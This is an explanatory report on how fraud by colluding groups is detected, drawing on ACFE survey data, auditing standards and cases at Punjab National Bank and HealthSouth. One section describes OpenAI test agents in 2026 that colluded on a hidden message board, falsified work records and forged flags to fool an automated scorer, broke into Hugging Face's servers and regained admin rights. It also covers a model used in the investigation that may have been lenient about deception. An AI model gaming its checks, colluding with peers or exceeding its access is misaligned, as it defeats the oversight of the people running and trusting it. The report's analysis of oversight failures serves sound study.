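Surveys also ask examiners to estimate total losses, including those from undetected fraud, but the estimates are too rough to settle this. In the 2026 edition, examiners estimated that an organisation loses 5% of its revenue to fraud each year. ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies 2025 Benchmarking Report* (2025) gives a median estimate of 2.5% for US public companies. Both estimates could be right because they cover different organisations, but neither is based on a count of hidden frauds, and neither separates fraud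 by groups from fraud by individuals.

### Organisations with and without each control

For each of 18 anti-fraud controls, ACFE compares the median loss and duration of frauds at victim organizations that had the control with those at victim organizations that lacked it. The table shows six of the 2026 comparisons, and the last column gives the 2024 difference in losses.

| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without | Lower loss in 2026 | Lower loss in 2024 |
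|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 months | 55% | 60% |
| Data monitoring and analysis | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 months | 53% | 50% |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months | 50% | 63% |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months | 49% | 23% |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months | 33% | 50% |
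| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 / $108,000 | 8 / 12 months | 7% | 24% |

Only some of these differences are stable. Management review, data monitoring and surprise audits were associated with losses at least 50% lower in both editions, but the difference for rotation or leave more than doubled. According to the accounting firm KPM, the median loss at organisations with rotation or leave was $64,000 in the 2022 edition, $115,000 in 2024 and $65,000 in 2026. Rotation and leave are unlikely to have become much less effective and then recovered within four years, so much of the movement is probably due to chance or a change in the organisations sampled. ACFE also treats rotation and leave as one control, which makes the figure less useful to anyone choosing between them, such as a bank whose supervisor expects it to require leave.

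Whistleblower rewards do surprisingly badly in the ACFE survey, given how much the economic models rely on rewards for reporting. But ACFE doesn't report how large the rewards were. The survey also includes only frauds that took place, so it leaves out any that a control prevented, such as when a reward deters two employees from colluding.

There are two strong reasons not to read the differences as the effect of the controls. One is that organisations with a given control tend to have others. ACFE found hotlines at 85% of victims with at least 100 employees and 24% of smaller ones, and surprise audits at 52% and 16%. All 18 controls were associated with lower losses. The median loss was 50% lower at organisations with a code of conduct, the same difference as for surprise audits. Only 12% of victims had no code of conduct, and these organisations probably lacked much else too. If each of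 the 18 differences were a separate effect and the effects compounded, an organisation with every control would cut its typical loss by more than 99.9%. That is implausible, so the differences must overlap or reflect something else about the organisations.

The other reason is that a control can change which frauds an organisation discovers. For example, two identical companies might each suffer five frauds, costing $10,000, $20,000, $50,000, $200,000 and $500,000. The company without surprise audits finds only the three largest, so its median loss is $200,000. The company with surprise audits finds all five, so its median is $50,000. The second company appears to lose 75% less per fraud, although both lost the same amounts. A control that deters petty theft but not large frauds would raise the median and look harmful.

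Data monitoring shows how hard the figures are to interpret. Organisations that had it lost about half as much per fraud, yet automated monitoring was the initial means of detection in only 3% of cases. Even if all those cases came from the 49% of organisations with data monitoring, it would have directly exposed only about 6% of their frauds. The rest of the difference would have to come from deterrence, auditors' own use of the data, or the kind of organisation that invests in monitoring. Experiments that assign audits at random avoid this problem.

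Even if the controls did cause the lower losses, that would not show they work against collusion, because ACFE does not break the comparisons down by number of perpetrators. Suppose an employer has three frauds by individuals, each costing $150,000, and two by pairs, each costing $300,000, so the median loss is $150,000. If a new control halves the losses from individuals but has no effect on those from pairs, the median falls to $75,000. That 50% drop is almost exactly the difference ACFE reports for surprise audits. A control that halved both kinds of loss would produce the same median.

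Management review may well have a smaller effect on collusion, since the reviewing manager could be the accomplice. Surprise audits bring in someone else, so they might do better. These inferences are based on how the controls work, and ACFE's tables cannot confirm them.

### Research on people who commit fraud together

*Collusive Fraud* (2017), a study in the *Journal of Forensic Accounting Research*, uses ACFE's case data from 2002 to 2013 to compare group frauds with frauds by one person. It finds that the leaders of group frauds are more likely to be younger men with close ties to customers or vendors and a "wheeler-dealer" attitude. The study is exploratory by its own description. It also has the same selection problem as the survey, because it includes only groups and individuals who were caught.

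In its 2026 survey, ACFE reports that perpetrators had an unusually close association with a vendor or customer in 17% of all cases and 29% of corruption cases. Perpetrators in 84% of cases showed at least one of the roughly 20 warning signs on ACFE's list, most commonly living beyond their means. The 84% figure resembles *recall*, the share of true cases that a detector catches. But the survey includes no honest employees, so it provides no *false-alarm rate*, the share of honest cases that a detector flags.

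The 84% is little help in judging whether the signs are useful without a false-alarm rate, the share of honest employees who also show them. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 10 of them dishonest, and 40% of the honest ones show at least one sign (many people have money troubles or are irritable at work). If the company flagged everyone who showed a sign, it would flag about 8 dishonest employees and 396 honest ones. Examiners also describe the perpetrator after they know who is guilty, which probably makes suspicious behaviour easier to remember.

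Interviews with offenders can help explain how the groups form. In *The Ties that Bind*, Free and Murphy (2015) interviewed 37 people convicted of frauds that included insider trading, money laundering and financial statement fraud. They argue that auditing research has focused too much on lone offenders. In the interview with QSB Insight, Murphy connects the decision to join a fraud to the type of bond between the offenders. This usefully corrects the economic models, in which the supervisor joins because the worker offers her enough money. If she joins out of friendship or loyalty, making side payments harder may have little effect, and separating the pair seems more promising.

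Some accomplices may join because of their boss's power over them. *The Role of Power in Financial Statement Fraud Schemes* examines how top managers recruit others into such schemes. A bookkeeper whose job depends on the finance director would find it hard to refuse, even if the director offered her nothing. Rotating bookkeepers would not help much if each new one still reported to the same director. It would probably be better to give the bookkeeper a different boss, or at least a way to report the director to someone the director does not control.

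## Three documented cases: a bank, a hospital company and a group of AI agents

Court papers, internal reports and hearings show, for a few large cases, the order in which controls failed and why nobody spoke up sooner. ACFE's survey cannot show this because it reduces each fraud to a few answers on a form. Two of the cases here are frauds by people, at Punjab National Bank in India and at the American hospital company HealthSouth. In the third, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 worked together against the test.

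### Punjab National Bank

A *letter of undertaking* is a bank's promise to repay a customer's loan from a bank abroad if the customer fails to. A jeweller in Mumbai can use one to borrow overseas at a lower rate than at home.

Punjab National Bank (PNB) divided the work of issuing these guarantees among several people, according to its officials' statements, summarised in Westminster Magistrates' Court's *The Government of India V Nirav Deepak Modi* (2021). The branch head approved a guarantee if the customer had a large enough credit limit or deposited 110% of the amount in cash. Staff in the foreign exchange department then sent the guarantee to the foreign bank over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international business. At the same time, they entered it in PNB's ledger and charged the customer a commission. Each SWIFT message also required two people, one to write it and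 another to review it.

PNB alleges that Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager at its Brady House branch in Mumbai, issued more than 1,200 guarantees from 2011 to 2017 to companies that the jeweller Nirav Modi controlled. The companies had no credit limit for the guarantees, which were missing from the ledger. Borrowing under new guarantees paid off the loans that came due under old ones. The last 150 guarantees, from February to May 2017, were worth about $1 billion. Modi and Shetty deny wrongdoing. The London court found that Modi had a case to answer, which is not a finding of guilt, and he was still fighting extradition in July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nirav Modi Extradition on Hold Until Legal Proceedings Conclude* (2026).

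The sender and the reviewer were supposed to be different people, but Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), a Reuters story, reports that Shetty, and at times a junior colleague, had passwords that let one person fill both roles. A PNB executive told Reuters that staff took such shortcuts when the branch was busy. Shetty should also have needed a senior signature for anything above 2.5 million rupees, but PNB's investigators found that he had unlimited approval powers and could not explain why. The average guarantee in the last batch was for about 433 million rupees, or 173 times his proper limit.

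Someone who holds both passwords doesn't need a reviewer to collude with him. The court instead found evidence of collusion between the customer and two managers at the bank, Shetty and Yashwant Joshi.

Several later checks should have caught the missing entries. SWIFT was not linked to the ledger, so PNB's rules required the branch to compare the two by hand every day, but it didn't. That one activity "would have nailed the whole act at the incipient stage", according to the bank's internal report, which Reuters obtained and Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018) reprinted. The regional office received only two of the branch's twelve monthly reports in 2017 and still certified that the branch had complied. Senior inspectors visited ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported nothing adverse.

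The investigators listed failings by 54 officials, and police charged eight of them. The investigators did not say whether the people who failed to monitor the branch knew about the fraud. If most of them did not, then few people at PNB colluded, and the conspirators needed little help because almost everyone else accepted their work without checking it.

Outside checks also failed. Two of PNB's external auditors told Reuters that they could not have known about transactions that were not in the books. In October 2016, the central bank asked PNB how it used SWIFT. According to Business Standard, police allege that executives misled it by replying that staff sent messages only after making the ledger entries. The central bank had asked the right question, but it got the answer from the organisation it was checking. Comparing a sample of messages from SWIFT with the ledger would have shown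 whether the reply was true.

### How a change of staff exposed the guarantees

Shetty retired on 31 May 2017, and Supriya Sakhare took over part of the import work. In October and November, she sent six new guarantees for Modi's companies on the instructions of her supervisor, Joshi. She tried to enter them in the ledger, and after some system errors they were recorded on 11 January 2018.

Five days later, Joshi told Dinesh Bhardwaj, an assistant general manager, that the companies wanted another $50 million or so. Bhardwaj said they would have to deposit the full amount in cash. He also learned that eight of Shetty's guarantees would fall due on 25 January and that the branch had no ledger entries or documents for them. The companies protested that they had used such a facility for years, but could not produce any approval for it. PNB reported the eight guarantees, worth $44 million, to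 the police on 29 January, and within a month it had found all 150.

The court's account suggests that at least one of the people who took over from Shetty was willing to continue. Joshi is himself an alleged conspirator, and Sakhare said Joshi had told her in December that Modi had asked him to keep issuing guarantees without cash or ledger entries. Early news reports said instead that Shetty's successor turned Modi down (Financial Advisor quotes the bank's complaint to this effect). The scheme failed because it needed a constant supply of new guarantees, and after Shetty left, these had to pass through several people who did not all cooperate.

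Enforcing PNB's rotation rule would have brought this test forward by years. The rule limited officers to three years in one office, so Shetty should have left Brady House in 2013. He stayed for seven years, despite three transfer orders.

Mandatory leave might have worked even sooner. The branch issued nearly four unrecorded guarantees a week on average, so anyone who stood in for Shetty for two weeks would probably have received a request for one. Whether the request exposed anything would have depended on who received it, since Joshi might have sent the guarantee but Bhardwaj would presumably have asked for the cash.

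### HealthSouth

HealthSouth, based in Birmingham, Alabama, was one of the largest American operators of rehabilitation hospitals and outpatient surgery centres. Its hospitals sent their financial results to headquarters, where finance staff combined them. The chief financial officer (CFO) and the chief executive approved the company's accounts. An internal audit department checked the hospitals, and Ernst & Young audited the company as a whole.

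The staff at HealthSouth's headquarters who combined the results also falsified them. In March 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused the company of overstating its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. Later estimates were higher. According to the SEC's complaint, senior officers compared each quarter's results with what Wall Street expected, and accounting staff then met to make up the difference with false entries. They called the shortfall the "hole", the entries that filled it "dirt" and themselves "the family".

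Fifteen people pleaded guilty, including all five who had served as CFO. The founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In a 2009 civil case, an Alabama judge found that he had taken part and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

PNB let one person hold two roles, but HealthSouth assigned preparing and approving to different people, who colluded. Another approver from the same department would have helped little, because the fraud already involved controllers, their assistants and a succession of CFOs.

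Ernst & Young depended heavily on the people it was auditing. Its staff tested samples of entries against documents that HealthSouth's finance department supplied, and took their questions to the same department. HealthSouth's internal auditors could not provide an independent check. Their former head told a House subcommittee in 2003 that they had no access to the headquarters ledger, so they were checking the hospitals while the false entries were being made at headquarters.

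One warning did reach the outside auditors, Ernst & Young. In 2002, Michael Vines, a bookkeeper who had left HealthSouth, wrote to them and named accounts that he thought contained false entries. The auditors asked HealthSouth's managers about the accounts and accepted their explanation. They therefore relied on evidence from inside the company to judge an independent person's warning. The central bank's question to PNB had the same weakness.

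The fraud ran from at least 1996 to 2003, and several things probably kept people quiet that long. Each quarter's false earnings raised what investors expected next, so the gap between reported and actual earnings grew, and anyone who stopped making false entries would have exposed the earlier ones. Everyone who had taken part could also be prosecuted. Aaron Beam, the first CFO, left in 1997 and said nothing for six years, although he no longer had a job there to protect.

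Those who had not taken part had little reason to think that speaking up would help. Diana Henze, a finance manager, told the same House subcommittee that she had taken her suspicions to the compliance office in the late 1990s. Her complaint led nowhere, and the company passed her over for promotion. Colleagues who knew about this would have learned that reporting cost something and achieved nothing. (The guilty participants later stressed their fear of Scrushy as well. That may be true, but it was also the most useful thing they could tell a sentencing judge.)

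Staying silent became riskier in the summer of 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act required chief executives and CFOs to certify their companies' accounts personally, and set a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. Weston Smith, the CFO at the time, certified the accounts in August and stepped down as CFO soon afterwards. Meanwhile, the SEC had begun to investigate a sale of shares that Scrushy had made shortly before the company announced bad news. In March 2003 Smith went to federal prosecutors. William Owens, another former CFO, then recorded a conversation with Scrushy for the FBI, and agents searched the company's headquarters.

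This fits the economic model of confession quite well. In the earlier example, an investigation that raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% would raise the expected penalty for staying silent from 6 to 30. But the model assumes that the first person to confess goes free, and Smith received 27 months in prison. He may have had other reasons to come forward, and the new law doesn't deserve all the credit, because investigators were already looking at the company.

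### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and return a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An automated scorer decided whether each agent had passed. The agents were supposed to work alone, each in its own isolated environment without open internet access.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI confirmed that their figure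 was accurate, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards turned off for the test.

None of these agents was meant to check another, and the scorer did not join them, so their cooperation is closer to what ACFE counts as group fraud than to collusion in the strict sense. It still matters for oversight because the agents' main project was to deceive the scorer.

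ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the required way. This was an accident, but it gave many agents a task they could not complete honestly. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). HealthSouth's accountants had a similar problem each quarter, when the real results fell short of what Wall Street expected.

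Within hours of meeting, the agents could produce correct flags without doing the tasks. However, they believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work to see how they had got the answers. Most of their joint effort went into making a false success look genuine, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up the check they were worried about. The prospect of someone reading the records, which an auditor would hope deters cheating, seems instead to have led the agents to put more work into concealment, at least where they could not pass honestly.

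At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. The researchers saw no sign that the agents had falsified records on a large scale or had, by 13 July, found a general way to deceive the scorer, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to see.

The agents cooperated without needing side payments. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent handed out much of the work and had others recruit agents that had little of their budget left and therefore little to lose. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their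 task. They joined because they expected it to help the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain part of this behaviour.

### Who noticed the agents

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. The agents had broken into its servers on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to an AI-assisted system that looks for unusual patterns in the company's security data. At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

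On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents' activity inside the company's own systems that had no apparent link to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its logs contained the name of an OpenAI server. The match between the two companies' separate records identified the attacker.

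OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier warnings. Agents began leaving each other notes in a shared software store on 12 May, and a team at the company noticed message board activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test and its improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents had a new board the next day.

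According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time why the agents' communication mattered. Staff had seen the message board, but they had treated the outage and the security weaknesses as separate technical faults. Nobody seems to have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone were writing to each other. PNB's inspectors, by contrast, could say that the evidence was missing from the ledger.

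Closing one channel also left the agents' habits in place. An earlier board had been available during part of the research model's training, so the model may have learned to look for one. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found access material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator rights. Replacing one AI model with another is a weak form of rotation if the new model can read what the old one left.

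### Investigators who relied on a model under investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in that time, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise them, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Sol was one of the two models in the incident. The team had no access to the other, which had done most of the work.

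The investigators acknowledge that Sol made mistakes they took some time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the episode, and it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the other agents on the message board had approved it.

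This resembles an auditor who accepts a false entry because the rest of the accounts department agreed to it. A second reviewer of the same kind added to the first one's leniency instead of correcting it. The investigators had no specific evidence that either agent had understated the deception on purpose, and shared error would be enough to explain the result.

Wijk and colleagues also "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied", partly because reading about agents that cooperated might have encouraged it to do the same. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected them. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe Sol had deceived them, but had no way to confirm it.

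The investigators' totals for messages and agents seem fairly reliable because they checked two separate sets of records, the messages and the transcripts, against each other. They took 100 random messages from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. PNB's branch had failed to make the same kind of comparison between SWIFT and its ledger. Sol's accounts of what particular agents intended deserve more caution.

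A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts to test whether Sol was unusually lenient. Hugging Face used such a model, GLM-5.2, for its own analysis because commercial models had refused to process the attack data, not because it wanted an independent check. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so Hugging Face could run it on its own machines. In principle, OpenAI could have allowed something similar without sending confidential transcripts outside the company.

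### Outsiders, newcomers and independent records

The three cases are poor evidence of how often collusion happens or what usually exposes it. Like ACFE's survey, they include only collusion that was discovered. They are also unusually large. PNB's last 150 guarantees were worth about 3,000 times ACFE's median loss for frauds by three or more people. The false-alarm rate of their warning signs is unknown, because nobody has counted the branches with late reports but no fraud, or the tests in which an odd alert was a false alarm.

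The accounts also have biases. Much of what we know about PNB comes from prosecutors and from bank staff who had reasons to blame Shetty, and much of the HealthSouth story comes from people who hoped for shorter sentences. The OpenAI incident involved one company's models in a test with reduced safeguards, so agents doing ordinary office work may behave differently.

With those limits in mind, the cases can still show how an arrangement may break, and they contain some useful failures.

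| | Punjab National Bank | HealthSouth | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How long it lasted** | March 2011 to January 2018 | At least 1996 to March 2003 | 12 May to 20 July 2026 |
| **Outsiders** | Auditors and the central bank missed it | Auditors missed it; the SEC's investigation added pressure | Hugging Face discovered the attack |
| **Newcomers** | Some of the staff who took over from Shetty followed the rules | New CFOs joined the fraud | Most new agents joined in |
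| **Independent records** | Guarantees due to foreign banks did not match the ledger | No clear role in the exposure | Hugging Face's records matched OpenAI's |

Outsiders helped most when they had their own evidence. Hugging Face could see the attack in its own logs. The foreign banks held PNB's guarantees and would demand payment on the due date, whatever PNB's ledger contained. Ernst & Young and India's central bank were outsiders too, but they relied on answers from the organisations they were checking. Hugging Face and the foreign banks also stood to lose if they did nothing, which probably made them more attentive.

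PNB and OpenAI could have used their own records to end the arrangements in their organisations much earlier. PNB had the SWIFT messages from the first day and needed only to compare them with the ledger. OpenAI had the agents' messages in its own storage for weeks. In both organisations, nobody was assigned to follow up the evidence, or was curious enough to do so, until later.

The evidence on newcomers is the most mixed. HealthSouth changed its CFO four times during the fraud, and each new CFO went along with it. All of them had already worked in the company's finance department. The agents that arrived at OpenAI's message board were mostly copies of the model that was already there, and had often been given equally hopeless tasks. At PNB, Joshi had apparently been drawn in as well, but Sakhare tried to make the ledger entries and Bhardwaj insisted on the cash. Anyone using rotation to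 break up collusion therefore has to consider where the replacement person or model comes from and whether they will face the same pressure as their predecessor.

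## What auditors do about collusion

Ernst & Young tested HealthSouth's entries against documents from the department that had falsified the entries. Auditing standards boards warn about such evidence and describe procedures for getting better evidence. Auditors use these procedures against fraud in general, so how well each one works against collusion depends on who would have to join the fraud to defeat it.

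### What the standards warn about

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues the international standard on fraud, ISA 240, and last revised it in *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025). *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, starting with the 2027 accounts for companies that use the calendar year. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, has adopted a nearly identical text, *Auditing Standard ASA 240* (2025).

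Auditors of American public companies follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) fraud standard, *AS 2401*. The board is considering whether to bring it closer to the international standard, but its staff were still drawing up a project plan in November 2026, according to PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The American Institute of CPAs has already approved a new fraud standard, the Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports.

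The IAASB and the PCAOB both warn, in almost the same words, that collusion can lead an auditor to find false evidence persuasive. The PCAOB describes three ways this can happen. Employees may present false evidence that the company's controls have been working. Several employees may give the same misleading explanation for an odd result. A third party colluding with the managers may confirm something untrue.

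Agreement between sources normally reassures an auditor. If a sales manager and a warehouse manager both blame a fall in stock on a flood, the second account makes the first more credible only if the managers did not agree on the story beforehand. When employees collude, an auditor may learn no more from ten matching documents than from one.

Both boards also accept that a properly performed audit may miss a fraud. The PCAOB notes that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so. It adds that procedures that are good at finding errors may be bad at finding fraud. These statements are convenient for audit firms, which investors may sue over missed frauds, but they are also realistic, given that external audit exposed only 2% of the frauds in ACFE's latest survey. The IAASB still says that the difficulty of detecting fraud does not justify settling for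 weak evidence.

### Asking someone outside the company

In an external confirmation, the auditor writes directly to a bank, customer or supplier and asks it to confirm a balance or the terms of a contract. This works however many employees are colluding, because none of them writes the reply. In one of the IAASB's examples, a bank replies that an offshore subsidiary's account does not exist, and the auditor finds that the company has overstated its cash.

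The method fails if insiders can intercept the letters, so the auditor has to keep control of them. If a manager refuses without a good reason to let the auditor send a request, the IAASB treats the refusal as a possible sign of fraud. A reply from an unfamiliar email address, or one without the original chain of messages, is also suspicious. The board also lists getting more replies than expected as a warning sign, presumably because real customers often don't answer.

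Confirmation fails if an accomplice at the bank or the customer answers the request. A contractor who has agreed with a site manager to charge an inflated price will confirm that price. The PCAOB suggests telephoning major customers and suppliers as well as writing to them, or addressing the request to a particular person. Either could help if the accomplice is one salesperson and the rest of the firm is honest.

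For large and unusual transactions, the PCAOB also tells auditors to evaluate whether the other party has the money to meet its obligations. A shell company can easily confirm that it owes $5 million, but showing that it could pay is harder.

### Surprise visits and physical inspection

Accomplices can prepare for an audit if they know what the auditor will test. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to build some unpredictability into what they test, when and how much. They might arrive at a branch unannounced, change their sampling method or look at amounts they would normally consider too small to matter.

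Suppose an auditor always examines payments above $50,000, and two employees make 20 false payments of $40,000 each. The usual test will find none of them. If the auditor also examines a random 5% of the smaller payments, the chance of picking at least one false payment is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

The auditor still has to recognise forged papers as false. If they fool the auditor half the time, the chance of discovering the fraud drops to about 40%. Surprise therefore works best when combined with evidence that the two employees could not have prepared.

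Physical inspection is one source of such evidence. An auditor who counts the cash or opens the boxes need not rely on anyone's paperwork, so it doesn't matter how many people signed it. Warehouse staff could still arrange the goods to mislead, and both boards advise auditors to look for boxes stacked around an empty space and to check the quality of liquids such as perfume. They also suggest counting the stock at every site on the same day, which prevents the managers of two warehouses from showing the auditor the same goods twice. However, an auditor cannot tell from a count who owns the goods or whether a customer owes the company money.

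### Entries made on a superior's orders

At HealthSouth, accounting staff made false entries to reach the profits their superiors wanted. Auditors look for this kind of fraud by testing journal entries, the records that make up the ledger. Both boards require these tests even when managers seem honest. Auditors concentrate on entries made at the end of a reporting period, and the PCAOB lists other features that false entries often have, such as round numbers, little explanation, a rarely used account or an author who doesn't usually make entries. Colluding staff may produce false documents when the auditor examines the support for the selected entries.

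Under the revised international standard, auditors must also get evidence that they have received all the entries. The IAASB suggests extracting data directly from the company's system, which makes it harder for finance staff to leave anything out. But even a complete copy of the ledger would not have shown Punjab National Bank's missing guarantees. An auditor could have found them only by starting from another record, such as the SWIFT messages.

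Estimates are harder to test because there may be no document that proves them wrong. Managers can agree that only $1 million of customers' debts will go unpaid, but they cannot control how many customers eventually pay. Both boards tell auditors to compare earlier estimates with what later happened. If a company's estimates were too optimistic three years in a row, it may have been unlucky, but the auditor has a reason to doubt the fourth year's estimate. This evidence arrives late, so it is less useful against a fraud that is still growing.

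### Interviews

Both boards suggest interviewing people who work in areas where the auditor suspects fraud, and people outside the finance department, such as sales staff. The international standard requires auditors to investigate inconsistencies between the answers. It makes sense to question people separately and ask about details they are unlikely to have rehearsed, such as who unloaded a delivery.

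Interviews are probably more useful for reaching people who know about a fraud but aren't part of it. Diana Henze, the HealthSouth finance manager whose complaint to the compliance office produced no result, might have told an outside auditor the same thing if one had asked her.

The IAASB requires auditors who find signs of collusion to reconsider how reliable their existing evidence is. If a treasury clerk and a bookkeeper colluded over one payment, the auditor can no longer trust the bookkeeper's other reconciliations, including those that looked normal.

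Auditors also have to be careful about whom they tell. The PCAOB wants them to report fraud by senior managers directly to the audit committee, the board members who oversee the accounts. The AUASB adds that, to protect a whistleblower's identity, the law may prevent an auditor from passing on what the whistleblower has disclosed, even to the company's managers.

All of this assumes that the auditor is independent of the people under audit, an assumption that researchers have tested in randomised trials.

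### Mandatory leave in banks

In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve tells American banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. It reasons that most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer's continual presence.

For example, a clerk might steal a payment from customer A and hide the theft by recording customer B's next payment as A's. Now B's account looks unpaid, so he records C's payment as B's, and so on. He has to keep this up for as long as the money is missing. If he is away when C pays, a colleague will record C's payment correctly. B's account will still look unpaid, and B will complain when a reminder arrives.

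The Federal Reserve, which last revised its detailed guidance in October 2025, sets several conditions. The most important is that another employee does the absent person's daily work, because if the work waited for the clerk to return, he could make the false entries then. The bank must also cut off his remote access, so that he can't make them from home, and must not let colleagues carry out his instructions.

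The absence has to be long enough for all pending transactions to clear, so two weeks may be too short for some jobs. Managers can grant exceptions, but they should document each one and tell the internal auditors.

Leave will not expose a fraud that needs no regular attention, such as a single theft or an inflated contract whose invoices look normal to the stand-in. It may also fail to expose a fraud that needs attention only every few months. HealthSouth's staff filled the gap in the accounts each quarter, so two weeks off in the middle of a quarter might have revealed nothing.

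The most serious gap for detecting collusion is that the stand-in may be the accomplice. If two traders always cover for each other, neither one's absence will expose anything. The bank could choose a stand-in from another team or send both traders away at the same time. It could also choose the dates, so that employees cannot pick a quiet fortnight.

The Federal Reserve accepts continuous rotation of assignments as an alternative, particularly for small banks. Rotation can also break up relationships that would survive a two-week holiday, such as one between a contract manager and a supplier. The Serious Fraud Office's *Employee and contractor rotation* recommends moving contract managers for this reason, and suggests reviewing how long people have been in their posts as well as confirming that a rotation policy exists. Punjab National Bank had a policy, but a list of officers and their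 start dates would have shown that Gokulnath Shetty had stayed years past the limit. Neither agency gives data on the number of frauds exposed by leave or rotation, and ACFE's comparisons are too unstable to provide an estimate.

### Matching employees to suppliers

Auditors can also search a company's records for undeclared connections. The IAASB suggests comparing the supplier and employee lists to find shared addresses or phone numbers, and searching the payroll for duplicate addresses or bank accounts. Comparing suppliers' bank accounts with employees' would work the same way.

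A match might reveal that a purchasing clerk owns one of the company's suppliers, even if everyone who approved the invoices colluded. Many matches will be innocent, because married colleagues share an address and an employee's husband may run a catering firm that legitimately supplies the company. The search will usually miss kickbacks from an established supplier, which has its own premises and bank account.

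### Screens for bidding rings

In a bidding ring, companies that should be competing for a contract agree on who will win it and at what price. In one of the IAASB's examples, the winner pays the others through sham consulting contracts. The bidders are not the buyer's employees, but the buyer relies on each of them to keep the others' prices down, much as an employer relies on one employee to check another's work.

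Auditors use statistical screens to look for signs of a ring in the bids themselves. The losing members have to bid safely above the chosen winner without looking suspiciously high, so their bids may bunch together. Here are two invented tenders for similar work.

| | Lowest bid | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competing firms** | $92,000 | $97,000 | $104,000 | $111,000 |
| **Ring** | $110,000 | $115,000 | $116,000 | $117,000 |

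The two lowest bids are $5,000 apart in both tenders. The losing bids are $7,000 apart on average when the firms compete, but $1,000 apart in the ring. A screen can divide the first gap by the second and flag any tender where the result is unusually high. The result is 0.7 for the competing firms and 5 for the ring. A simpler screen divides the standard deviation of all the bids by their average. This gives about 7% for the competing firms and 2% for the ring, so a low figure is suspicious.

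Other screens track who wins over time, since ring members may take turns. If four equally strong firms competed independently for 12 contracts, the chance of them winning in the same order three times in a row would be about one in 700,000. But real firms' bids are not independent from one contract to the next. A builder who has just won a large job may be too busy to bid low for the next one, which would produce some rotation without any agreement. Firms that buy the same materials at the same prices may also submit similar bids without colluding.

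As with ACFE's warning signs, most of the cases a screen flags can be honest if guilty ones are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a screen catches 80% of the rigged tenders but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 40 rigged tenders and 95 honest ones, so about seven in ten flagged tenders are honest. The screen classifies 89.5% of all tenders correctly, which is less than the 95% it would get by flagging nothing.

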